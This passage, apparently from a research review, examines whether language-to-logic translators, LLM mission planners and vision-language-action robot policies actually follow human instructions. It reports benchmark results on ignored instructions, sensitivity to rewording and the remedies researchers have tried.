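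A different speaker can break the assumption even if the tasks stay the same. One instruction used by Sundarsingh and colleagues required the robot to stay out of region 5 until it reached street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the delivery may begin at any time, or that it may begin only after the robot reaches street 4. They treated the first reading as correct and the second as an error. They acknowledge that the system may perform worse for a user who reads such sentences differently from the person who supplied the calibration data.

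The formulas in the NL2RCtrl experiment came from a benchmark by Bayat and colleagues, in which a program generated them at random, so they did not express any person's intention. Fixed rules turned the formulas into stilted English, three LLMs paraphrased the results, and one of the three then rewrote them as instructions to a robot. The rewriting prompt includes an example instruction that if the robot is in green, it must always stay in yellow. By the benchmark's conventions, this is green → G yellow. With no G at the front, the condition applies only to the first moment, so a robot that starts outside green satisfies the formula whatever it does next. Most people would probably understand this instruction as a standing rule, G(green → G yellow). A test of exact equivalence would mark that answer wrong, while a test of language inclusion would accept it because the standing rule is stricter.

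Some of the measured errors were faults in the sentences. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every LLM had failed to translate, and in total rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases in the benchmark. This raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues used contains 114 sentences that each appear with conflicting reference formulas, so a translator that always gives the same answer must sometimes be wrong. (A combined formula could satisfy both references if they are compatible.)

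Real instructions could produce more errors than benchmark sentences, or fewer. They usually have a simpler logical structure than random formulas, which should help. But they also leave much of what the person wants unsaid, whereas a benchmark sentence is meant to state everything in its formula.

An organisation could calibrate the system on its own users' requests, but someone would have to confirm the intended formula for each request. Bayat and colleagues' software makes this easier by translating the formula back into plain English with fixed rules and asking the user to approve it. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how well users catch errors this way. A user who reads "always, if blue holds, then eventually yellow holds" could easily approve it without realising that it allows the vehicle to avoid blue altogether.

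### Feasible plans that miss the mission

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a planning study, measured the gap between satisfying the formulas and doing what the person asked. An LLM wrote both a task plan and a set of STL formulas for missions involving several machines. A checker tested whether the plan and the formulas contradicted each other on the order of tasks. A synthesis tool then searched for a feasible run, and if it failed, the LLM received a report on which constraint or machine was responsible. The tool returns a single trajectory, so its guarantee is narrower than that of a controller that wins against every possible opponent.

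In the paper's main example, two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. A robot arm must then unload them. The LLM's first plan started the unloading at the same time as the driving, and the checker caught the contradiction. In the second plan, the direct routes crossed and the trucks would have collided. The third sent one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which it could not complete in 20 seconds at one metre per second. The fourth gave each truck a 20-metre route and kept them about seven metres apart at their closest.

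Dai and colleagues tested four missions in each of seven settings, with five attempts at each mission. They counted an attempt as a generation success if the synthesis tool found a feasible run, and as a verified success if that run also satisfied the original sentence. They checked this with scripts and by hand. With GPT-5, 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) were generation successes and 123 (87.9%) were verified successes, so only five of the feasible runs failed the mission.

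Four of those five failures came from one setting, in which several household robots cleaned up spills, made breakfast and delivered food. On the two hardest missions there, the tool found a feasible run in all ten attempts, but only six of the runs followed the instruction. The tool's output alone did not show that the other four had failed.

The feedback accounted for much of the success. Without the check between plan and formulas, the verified rate with GPT-5 fell to 73.6%. The rate was 63.6% when the feedback to the LLM said only that an error had occurred, and it was 54.3% when the LLM could not replan after a failed synthesis.

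Feedback can also make the plan depart from the instruction. In the truck example, the LLM sometimes responded to a reported collision by sending the trucks one after the other, which avoided the collision but dropped the requirement that they move "in parallel". The new plan was safe and the synthesis succeeded, so the tool reported no failure. The consistency checker cannot catch this if the LLM leaves the requirement out of both the plan and the formulas, because the two then agree.

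## Does a robot that completes its task follow the instruction?

Suppose someone tells a robot in a kitchen with one bowl to "pick up the bowl", and it does. The run passes every check on the result, but it would look the same if the robot always picked up the bowl in that kitchen, whatever anyone said. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no reward code or logical formula to inspect, so the obvious test is to change the instruction, keep the kitchen the same and see whether the robot does something else.

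### How developers build a VLA

Developers start with a vision-language model (VLM) and train it to produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name, made by the company Physical Intelligence, which has two main parts. A VLM with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) receives the instruction, images from up to four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the VLM's internal activity to produce the next 50 movement commands, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then the model receives new images and produces 50 more.

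Training is behaviour cloning on a large scale. The developers adjust the parameters to maximise the average, over all the demonstrations, of

log π(a | o, ℓ)

where a is a demonstrated stretch of movement, o is what the cameras and joint sensors reported, and ℓ is the instruction. The policy scores better by making the demonstrator's movements more probable. The formula is indifferent to whether the improvement comes from o or from ℓ.

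Many VLAs approximate this with a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated movement with random noise, and the action expert learns to predict the movement minus the noise. If the demonstrated movement is 10 degrees and the noise is 2, an equal mixture is 6, and the correct prediction is 10 − 2 = 8. To produce a new movement, the model starts from noise and takes several steps in the predicted direction. Starting at 2, five steps of 8/5 = 1.6 reach 10. If half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicted the average demonstration would steer into it, while flow matching can produce either route.

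Before using a VLA on a particular robot or benchmark, researchers usually fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on a much smaller set of demonstrations from that setting.

### When the picture gives the task away

For many robot datasets, an operator repeats one task again and again in one scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use Bayes' rule to work out what this does to the instruction:

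π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

Here v is the image, and p(a | v) is the probability of a movement given the image but no instruction. Suppose half the demonstrations in a kitchen are paired with "pick up the bowl" and half with "pick up the mug". Given only the image, each instruction has a probability of 1/2. The probability of the bowl instruction is 1 if the arm reaches for the bowl and 0 if it reaches for the mug. For that instruction, the fraction is therefore 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2 for reaching towards the bowl and 0 for reaching towards the mug, so the instruction doubles the probability of reaching for the bowl and rules out reaching for the mug.

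If every demonstration in that kitchen is about the bowl, both probabilities are 1 and so is the fraction. The words then make no difference, so a policy that ignores them can fit the training data as well as one that follows them.

Other features of the data probably make the model rely more on the image than on the instruction. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *LA4VLA* that one demonstration contains hundreds or thousands of images paired with actions but usually only one sentence. The image also takes up ten to a hundred times as much of the model's input as the instruction.

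Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instructions removed to see how well a policy could perform without them. They tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks from RoboCasa and on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. Researchers usually report results on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies where objects are, Object varies what the robot must pick up, Goal varies what it must do, and Long has tasks with several stages.

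| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

All ten tasks in Goal start from the same arrangement of objects, so a policy without instructions has no information about which task to perform. If it chose one of the ten at random and performed it as well as the normal policy does, it would succeed 9.7% of the time.

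These figures show that a high score on RoboCasa or on three of the four LIBERO suites is no evidence of instruction following. A policy trained with instructions may still use them, and the 97.4% score on the Goal suite suggests that it does, because a score that high is possible only if the words affect what the robot does.

### Asking for a different object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested policies trained with instructions. In each of the ten LIBERO Object scenes, they changed only the instruction, so that it named one of five other objects in view. In the scene where the robot had always fetched the ketchup, for example, the instruction became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". Each alternative was the target in another training scene, so the policies had already learned to carry out the same instruction there.

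The researchers tested two VLAs, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. They repeated the test with the VLAs on a real robot in six scenes. The table shows which object each policy went for and how often it completed the task with that object.

| Policy | Went for requested object | Completed | Went for original object | Completed |
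|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Fast-WAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Poor manipulation can't explain the failures, because the policies usually handled the wrong object well. Each of the four policies scored at least 98% on this suite with the original instructions.

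In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. π0.5 completed 93.8% of runs on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of runs when the object changed, 31.7% when the instruction asked for a drawer action instead, and 11.0% when the instruction described the other of two similar objects. When only the destination changed, for example from "on the plate" to "on the stove", it failed in all 260 runs.

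Some of those changed destinations were in the Goal suite, where π0.5 normally has to use the words. It had apparently learned to tell ten sentences apart without learning what "on the stove" adds to a sentence's meaning. Detecting this failure requires a different test from detecting whether the model ignores the instruction.

Lin and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. They trained a small VLA on single movements such as "move upward to approach the target", then measured how often it moved in the stated direction. It did so in 98% of 100 cases with the usual image, 63% with no image, and 66% with a mismatched image of the same scene. With an image from a run in the opposite direction, the figure fell to 35%. The 63% and 66% results are hard to interpret, because a policy that has always had a matching image may behave erratically without one. The 35% result is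 stronger evidence that the image overrode the instruction, because guessing would give 50%.

### What happens to the words inside the policy

The instruction has some effect even where the scene determines the task. Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with random sentences built from templates, such as "The purple clock is resting next to the volcano", and counted how often the robot still did the original task. π0.5's rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO Object, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on Goal, which is about what a random choice among ten tasks would give.

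Results on other LIBERO variants were starker. Hou and Zhao report that LIBERO-PRO found policies that produced identical trajectories when the text was meaningless. LIBERO-Plus varied seven aspects of the tasks, and changes to the language caused the second-smallest drop in success. The effect of nonsense instructions evidently depends on the policy and the benchmark suite. A drop in success also doesn't prove that the policy understood the original instruction, since strange input can disrupt even a network that understands nothing.

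Jiang and colleagues also tried a milder change, replacing only the names of objects with random nouns, and π0.5 still completed 81.5% of the Goal runs. Their list of nouns to replace included "bowl" and "drawer" but not "stove", so the remaining words may have been enough to identify which of the ten instructions was given.

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the requested object's name from the internal activity of the two VLAs, and it was right almost every time. From this they conclude that the policy encodes the request but that the request does not control the action. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the probe read the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words. It would be surprising if "milk" could not be recovered there when the instruction contains it. A probe on the action expert's activity would show whether the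 request reaches the part that produces movements.

Jiang and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the movement. These models are transformers, which combine information from different parts of the input using weights called attention. The researchers multiplied the information each part passed to the action expert by these weights, then added up the results for that part. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 26–28% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. In GR00T N1.7, it ranged from about 12% to 23%.

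The instruction can affect success substantially even when its share is small. On RoboTwin, where the instruction supplied 1.7% of the total, replacing it with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%. One word can decide which of two objects the robot reaches for, even though nearly all the detail of the reach has to come from the image.

Where the attention goes may matter more than how much there is. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce. Jiang and colleagues present this as a representative case and do not claim that the attention caused the mistake.

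Their comparison of π0.5 before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO is the best clue to where the problem comes from. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of instructions grouped by object, so all the sentences about milk were close together, whatever the scene. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. A second analysis split the representations into 12 components and measured how much each depended on the object and on the scene. In every layer examined from the second onwards, all 12 had shifted from object towards scene.

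### Making the words necessary

If policies ignore instructions because the scene gives the task away, the natural remedy is training data in which it doesn't. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a benchmark on this principle. They measure how much the scene leaves open with scene entropy, the average uncertainty about the task for someone who knows only the starting scene. If all tasks have the same number of demonstrations, it is

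H = Σ (Kₛ / K) log₂ Kₛ

where Kₛ is the number of tasks that share scene s and K is the total number of tasks. A scene with one task contributes nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six groups of 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4:

H = (64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.807 + (4/75) × 2 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits

This is about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. The four LIBERO suites average 0.880 bits, nearly all of it from Goal, which has log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits. Long has 0.200 bits, and Spatial and Object have zero.

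The tasks belong to four families, which test spatial relations, properties such as colour and size, routes and final orientations, and simple logic ("if", "not", "first … then"). Each policy trains on 50 demonstrations per task and then faces four levels of test. With the training instruction "pick up the block to the right of the red ball", the levels work like this:

- L0 repeats a training instruction in the training layout.
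- L1 keeps the instruction but swaps the red ball with a green one, so a different block is now the right answer.
- L2 keeps the layout but uses a new combination of familiar words, such as "the block to the left of the red cylinder".
- L3 changes both.

Guo and colleagues test only movements that appear in the training data, and they score each stage of a run twice. The Intent Score records whether the robot went for the right object, place or branch of an "if", and the Execution Score records whether it then completed the movement. A robot that reaches for the right block and drops it still gets credit for intent. A fifth of the score depends on the robot not doing anything else after it finishes.

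The table gives Intent Scores averaged over the four families for six of the nine policies tested. The last row shows π0.5 with the instruction left blank.

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% | 36.1% |
| π0 | 93.6% | 43.5% | 26.7% | 29.8% |
| ACoT-VLA | 92.7% | 46.5% | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| Motus | 67.7% | 29.7% | 24.1% | 25.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64.1% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 22.0% |
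| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.5% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| π0.5, no instruction | 14.9% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 12.0% |

The other three, X-VLA, Lingbot-VLA and Fast-WAM, averaged between 34% and 39% across all levels. OpenVLA-OFT barely learned the training tasks, so its low scores on the harder levels are weak evidence of how well it follows instructions.

When the instruction was left blank, π0.5 fell from 92.1% to 14.9% at L0, which shows that the design worked and that the model was relying heavily on the words. But it had not learned to apply them to a new layout or in a new combination. Poor execution explains little of this, since its average Execution Score over all levels was 53.0%, close to its average Intent Score of 55.7%.

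The clearest evidence of what the policies had learned instead comes from the spatial family, where six of the nine scored exactly zero for intent when the balls changed places at L1. Choosing blocks at random would have scored higher, so these policies were probably still going to the spot where the correct block had been during training. They seem to have learned to associate "to the right of the red ball" with a fixed location on the table.

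A policy could reasonably learn this from those demonstrations. Within a group of tasks, the objects kept the same arrangement and moved by only one or two centimetres between runs, so the phrase always referred to one location. Nothing in the fine-tuning data favours the relation over the location, so a policy could have preferred the relation only because of its earlier training. RoboFollow prevents a policy from inferring the task from the scene, but the training layout still lets it link each phrase to a location without learning the relation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test training on more varied layouts.

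In a small pilot on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 runs with eight training instructions and 6 of 40 with eight new ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

### Remedies that helped and remedies that didn't

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, trains two versions of the policy side by side, one that receives the instruction and one that sees only the image. Training then adds a reward for information that links the action to the instruction and that the image alone doesn't supply. In terms of the earlier formula, it tries to increase

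log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v)

which is zero for a policy that ignores the words. The robot uses only the version with instructions, so the method doesn't slow it down.

LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that looks different from the training data, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. These benchmarks count completed tasks, so part of the gain could come from better handling of unfamiliar images. An experiment on a real robot is a more direct test of instruction following. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to identify the right vegetable. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 runs, compared with 71 for the same model without it. With a block of a colour absent from training, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 runs and the model without it in 2.

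Guo and colleagues tried LangForce and several other remedies on RoboFollow's second family of tasks, which concerns object properties. They built some of the resulting policies on Qwen3-VL, a stronger VLM that answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, compared with 3 for the VLM inside their fine-tuned π0.5.

| Policy, Intent Score | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
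| π0.5 with guidance (scale 1.2) | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| π0.5 with guidance (scale 1.5) | 43.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
| Policy built on Qwen3-VL | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
| The same, also trained on questions about its scenes | 68.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

The policy built on the stronger VLM did worse than π0.5 at every level, even though the VLM could answer questions about the scene. π0.5 also had far more robot training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the VLM. Continued training on questions and answers, meant to preserve the VLM's knowledge, made little difference at L0, and none of the three versions tried came close to closing the gap.

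Guidance amplifies the difference between what the policy would do with the instruction and what it would do without one. Guo and colleagues attribute its failure to the ambiguity of their scenes. On most benchmarks, the policy's prediction without an instruction is a sensible default, but when 16 tasks share a scene, that prediction is a guess, and amplifying the difference from it adds noise.

LangForce's poor result is consistent with the gains that Lian and colleagues report, because LangForce is designed for data in which the instruction is redundant, and Guo and colleagues had already removed that redundancy. A policy gets full credit for linking its action to the sentence even if it treats "to the right of the red ball" as a location.

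Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task helped only slightly, raising π0.5's L2 score from 33.5% to 37.8%. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised L3 from 41.5% to 53.0% but left L2 at about 32%.

Hou and Zhao instead added demonstrations of new tasks in old scenes. When they fine-tuned π0.5 on one such task, its success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%, but adding the other original tasks cut this to 4%. Training on 16 new tasks from three suites lowered success on those tasks from 26.2% to 6.2%. Hou and Zhao see this as a fundamental limit on how VLAs learn diverse instructions.

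That conclusion seems too strong. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 16 tasks that share one scene, with a third as many demonstrations per task, and it completed 89.4% of runs on the training instructions. Hou and Zhao used scripted demonstrations and fine-tuning that adjusted only a small set of added parameters on a single graphics card. Their set-up may explain their result, rather than anything fundamental about VLAs.

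Lin and colleagues address this by removing the images for part of the training. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, labelled each with a description such as "lower the object downward toward the target", and had the policy learn the movement from the words and joint positions alone. Compared with a policy that had no such preparation, mixing this with ordinary training raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points on the MetaWorld benchmark, 3.4 on LIBERO and 45 on a real robot. Without images, the policy can't learn which object a word refers to, so the gains probably come from better movement and less dependence on how the scene looks. They don't show whether the policy would fetch the milk in the ketchup scene.

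### Putting the trash in the dish bin

The strongest reply to these findings comes from π0.7, which Physical Intelligence described in April 2026. Ai and colleagues agree that a model trained on scenes where the robot always does the same thing will often ignore language in those scenes and copy the behaviour in the data. They address this with more varied data and a much fuller prompt.

The training data includes demonstrations from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes, runs by earlier models, failures, videos of people, and material from the web. Along with the task ("peel vegetables"), a prompt can contain:

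- the current step ("pick up the peeler")
- how long the run took, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake
- subgoal images, which show what each camera should see a few seconds later

Training randomly omits parts of the prompt, so the model can work with whichever parts it gets. When the robot is in use, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. A separate 14-billion-parameter model generates the subgoal images from the instruction and the current camera view.

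Two of the tests contradict the training data in much the same way as Jiang and colleagues' replaced targets. In the data, robots clearing a table put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a dish bin, but in one test the robot was told to do the opposite. In the other, it was told to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though the data for that task contained only the reverse. A policy that ignored the instructions would fail both tests. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 could follow the reversed instructions and did significantly better than the company's earlier models, which struggled.

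The subgoal images were critical in the microwave test. This suggests that the model that generates them, which had learned from large numbers of web images and videos, did much of the interpreting. It turned the sentence into an image of food in the fridge, and the robot policy then worked towards that image. This division of work makes no difference to the user, but it means the result is not evidence that the policy alone had learned to follow language over habit.

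π0.7 also followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, again significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6. It coped better with indirect requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". Longer unfamiliar tasks were beyond it if it had only one sentence to go on. Asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, but it could load the air fryer when a person talked it through the steps.

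Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% for tasks seen in training, and 60–80% for unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. These rates count failures of every kind, so the rate of failure from misunderstood instructions could be much lower than they suggest. The researchers concede that, with so much data, they can't be sure which tasks are new. The company's own operators ran the evaluations, on tasks the company chose.

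### How much is the fine-tuning to blame?

The benchmark studies fine-tune a general model on a few thousand demonstrations at most and then test it. π0.7 was not fine-tuned for its test tasks. General models may therefore follow instructions fairly well until narrow fine-tuning destroys the ability. The shift in π0.5 from grouping instructions by object to grouping them by scene fits this explanation. So does an experiment in which Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data. That version did much worse on short unseen tasks than one trained without a random fifth.

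But π0.5 and π0.6, which also learned from broad data, struggled with the reversed tasks in Physical Intelligence's own tests. Fine-tuning on a small benchmark can't explain that. Models trained on large datasets already seem to tend to follow the scene, and fine-tuning on one task per scene probably strengthens that tendency.

π0.5 is the closest there is to a model that has faced both kinds of test, and it did badly on both. π0.7 has faced only one. Jiang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues did not include it, and Ai and colleagues used neither LIBERO nor RoboFollow. A direct comparison would be to fine-tune π0.7 on LIBERO Object in the usual way, put it in the ketchup scene and ask for the milk. If it reached for the ketchup, anyone who adapts such a model with recordings of one job per workstation would have reason to expect the same problem.

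## What happens when the instruction is reworded or says how to do the task?

VLAs have trouble both when an instruction is reworded and when it says how to do the task. A robot that can follow "pick up the milk" should do the same thing when told to "grab the milk carton". If the person adds "by the cap", the robot should still pick up the milk but hold it differently.

### One-word edits

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for pairs of instructions for the same task that differ by a single edit but have significantly different success rates. π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO, turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". Watts and Cui also tested a version of the older π0 whose training included rewordings of each task to reduce this sensitivity to wording. It succeeded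 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% of the time without the word "purple".

Some effects of rewording follow patterns. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's score by 19 points and π0.5's by 56. Everyday names worked better than general words such as "drink" or "thing". Other effects are harder to explain. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the score by 44 points, and calling the eggplant "purple" lowered the score on a different task by 30.

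Watts and Cui ran each phrase 72 times with π0 or 50 times with π0.5, using the same starting layouts for every phrase. They discarded eight of the 23 significant results for π0.5 because the less successful phrase could have described several objects in view. They were looking for large differences, so the examples are not typical, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 426 candidate pairs for π0.5, about 21 would look significant by chance.

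On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning, 44% of pairs showed a significant gap of at least 18 points, which is too many to be explained by chance. On other tasks only 5% did, which is roughly what chance would produce. Deliberately convoluted wording cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks and made no measurable difference on the others. The policy seems to have learned to use the instruction's words on the fine-tuned tasks, but to depend on exact phrases. On other tasks it seems to hardly use the words at all.

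Watts and Cui then searched for the best phrase for each task. They had a VLM write 48 rewordings over three rounds, showing it the scores of earlier ones before each new round. With the standard instructions, π0 had scored 21 points lower on tasks whose instructions contained nouns missing from its training language. The best phrases reduced the gap to 3 points, and the improvement held on layouts not used to choose them. Much of the gap therefore came from the objects' names rather than from an inability to handle new objects. But finding the right name took hundreds of simulated runs per task, which is impractical for someone instructing a robot at home.

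### Rewriting the request

To make the search useful for new tasks, Watts and Cui turned its results into general rules:

1. They scored 5,453 pairs of tasks and phrases. Where they could simulate the task, the score was the success rate. Otherwise it was the error in the policy's gripper commands compared with a recorded demonstration, a rough substitute that had a correlation of 0.54 with success.
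2. An LLM read the scores and wrote 10 to 20 rules, such as using "plate" rather than "dish" and "on" rather than "onto".
3. Before each run, one model described the request in light of a picture of the scene, and another rewrote the request using the rules. The policy itself stayed the same.

The rules were tested with π0 on 12 tasks that had not been used as evidence for them. Some of the requests came from a survey in which 37 people watched videos of the tasks and wrote how they would ask an 8-year-old, an adult or a robot to do them.

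Success rose by 16–27% in relative terms, depending on the requests and the LLM that rewrote them. In absolute terms, success on requests written by people rose from 23.0% to about 28% when Claude rewrote them using the rules. About half of that gain came from rewriting alone, since Claude did 11% better with the rules than without them. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the same method raised success on fine-tuned tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and left success on other tasks unchanged. Much of the improvement came from a few substitutions. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 points on about nine of the 200 test phrases.

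The LLM replaces the user's words with ones the policy can already handle, but it doesn't improve the policy's own ability to interpret English. The replacement works well for "hot plate", but each rule depends on the user's choice of word carrying no information. If a plate and a baking dish are side by side on the counter, changing "dish" to "plate" sends the robot to the wrong one. This would be a translation error, and the policy could carry out the rewritten instruction perfectly. A person could catch the error by reading the new instruction before the robot moves, but in these experiments it went straight to the policy.

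### Voting and retraining

Another idea is to give the policy several rewordings of the instruction at every step and choose the action closest to those produced by the other rewordings. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenVLA on LIBERO Spatial. Success was 85.6% with the training instruction, 47.6% with one rewording and 53.2% with a vote among three rewordings, which was not significantly better than one.

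They explain the failure by splitting each action's error into a bias due to the wording and random noise. For the average of K actions,

expected squared error = (average bias)² + (average noise variance) / K

More votes reduce the second term but not the first. For example, if the correct turn is 10 degrees and four rewordings produce turns of 5, 6, 6 and 7 degrees, both the average and the most central answer are 6, which is 4 degrees too small.

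Retraining worked much better. Li and colleagues trained the policy for about another hour on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions. Rewording an instruction then raised success by 2 points, whereas before it had lowered success by 38. After the same amount of extra training on the original instructions, rewording still lowered success by 32 points, so the improvement came mostly from the new wordings. The benefit extended to phrasings that were not used in training.

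A policy that ignores its instructions would also pass a rewording test. To rule this out, Li and colleagues gave the policy the instruction for a different task in the same scene and found that it relied on the words as much as before. Across three policies, rewording lowered success only where the policy needed the instruction.

Rewording an instruction without changing the task is difficult. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 rewordings changed the task, although an LLM had approved them. Excluding those 78 did not significantly alter the measured losses.

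Li and colleagues' results do not necessarily conflict with the large swings in π0, which had also trained on rewordings. Li and colleagues measured an average over rewordings of ten familiar tasks, while Watts and Cui searched for the worst cases. A policy can do well on average and still fail when an instruction uses a particular word, such as "dish".

### Moving the instruction

In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) make the strongest case against using more rewordings as the main remedy. They argue that the problem is largely caused by where the instruction enters the model. A VLA usually processes the instruction together with the changing camera image, and the part that produces movements is sensitive to small changes in the combined result.

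Their evidence that the meaning survives rewording is good for some models. They compared the action that followed a reworded instruction with the actions for the ten original instructions in the same scene. The closest match was the action for the correct task 94% of the time in π0.5, 68% in VLA-Adapter and 52% in SmolVLA, compared with 10% by chance. In VLA-Adapter, they also identified 32 directions in the internal activity that separated original from reworded instructions on eight tasks. Removing these directions on the other two tasks raised success from 55% to 90%, although in only 20 runs.

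Another of their experiments is less convincing. They copied the internal features of the original instruction into a run with a reworded one, and success rose from 60% to 96%. They take this as proof that the correct information had survived the rewording, but the copied features would have supplied that information even if it had been lost.

As a remedy, they pass the instruction through T5, a text-only model, and feed the result in at the point where the policy combines language with the scene. They retrain the part of the policy that produces actions from scratch, using only the original instructions. They tested this on LIBERO-Para, which has 4,092 rewordings of the ten LIBERO Goal instructions.

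| Policy | Original wording, before → after | Reworded, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% → 98.0% | 46.8% → 70.9% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% → 78.0% | 4.5% → 49.1% |
| π0.5 | 93.0% → 91.0% | 73.6% → 75.6% |

Two of the policies gained 24 and 45 points without training on any reworded instructions. VLA-Adapter reached only 47.3% with T5 added and the old route still in place, so the placement mattered more than the extra text model. π0.5 gained just two points, probably because its much broader training had already covered many phrasings.

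In a small trial on a real robot, the unmodified VLA-Adapter made the same movement whatever the instruction and failed every run. The modified version succeeded in 50% of runs with the original wording and 40% with reworded instructions. It completed three of the six tasks every time with the original wording and never completed the other three. The rewordings were very mild, such as "grasp" for "pick up".

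*CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) separates language from movement. A text encoder turns each step of the instruction into a short code, a planner uses the code and the camera images to choose a series of motions, and a third network carries out the motions without access to the words. With the encoder trained on about 27,000 LLM-written rewordings, the system scored 81.1% on LIBERO-Para. On a matched set of runs, it succeeded 78.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for SmolVLA fine-tuned on the same rewordings.

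The codes also show whether a failure began in the encoder. The success rate was 91.0% when the encoder produced the right code and 27.2% when it didn't. Together with the overall success rate, these figures imply that the encoder produced the right code for about 84% of the rewordings, and that roughly three fifths of the failures began with a wrong code.

A system that treats different wordings alike needs a way to tell which differences matter. It could easily encode "lift the bowl" and "lift the bowl by its rim" identically, and the part that moves the arm would then never receive the detail about the rim.

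### Telling the robot how

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what-level instructions, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from how-level ones, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". It tests five VLAs, including two whose designers had tried to improve instruction following, on four simulated tasks.

In the offline test, the researchers collected 684 failed runs and had Gemini 3.1 Pro watch each video and write a correction, such as moving the gripper further right before closing it. They checked 50 corrections from across the study and judged that 44 identified the real cause of the failure. They then repeated each failed run from the same starting position.

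| Change in the repeated run | Runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|
| New random seed only | 20.9% |
| Neutral sentence added | 19.7% |
| Correction added | 10.2% |
| Opposite correction added | 8.2% |

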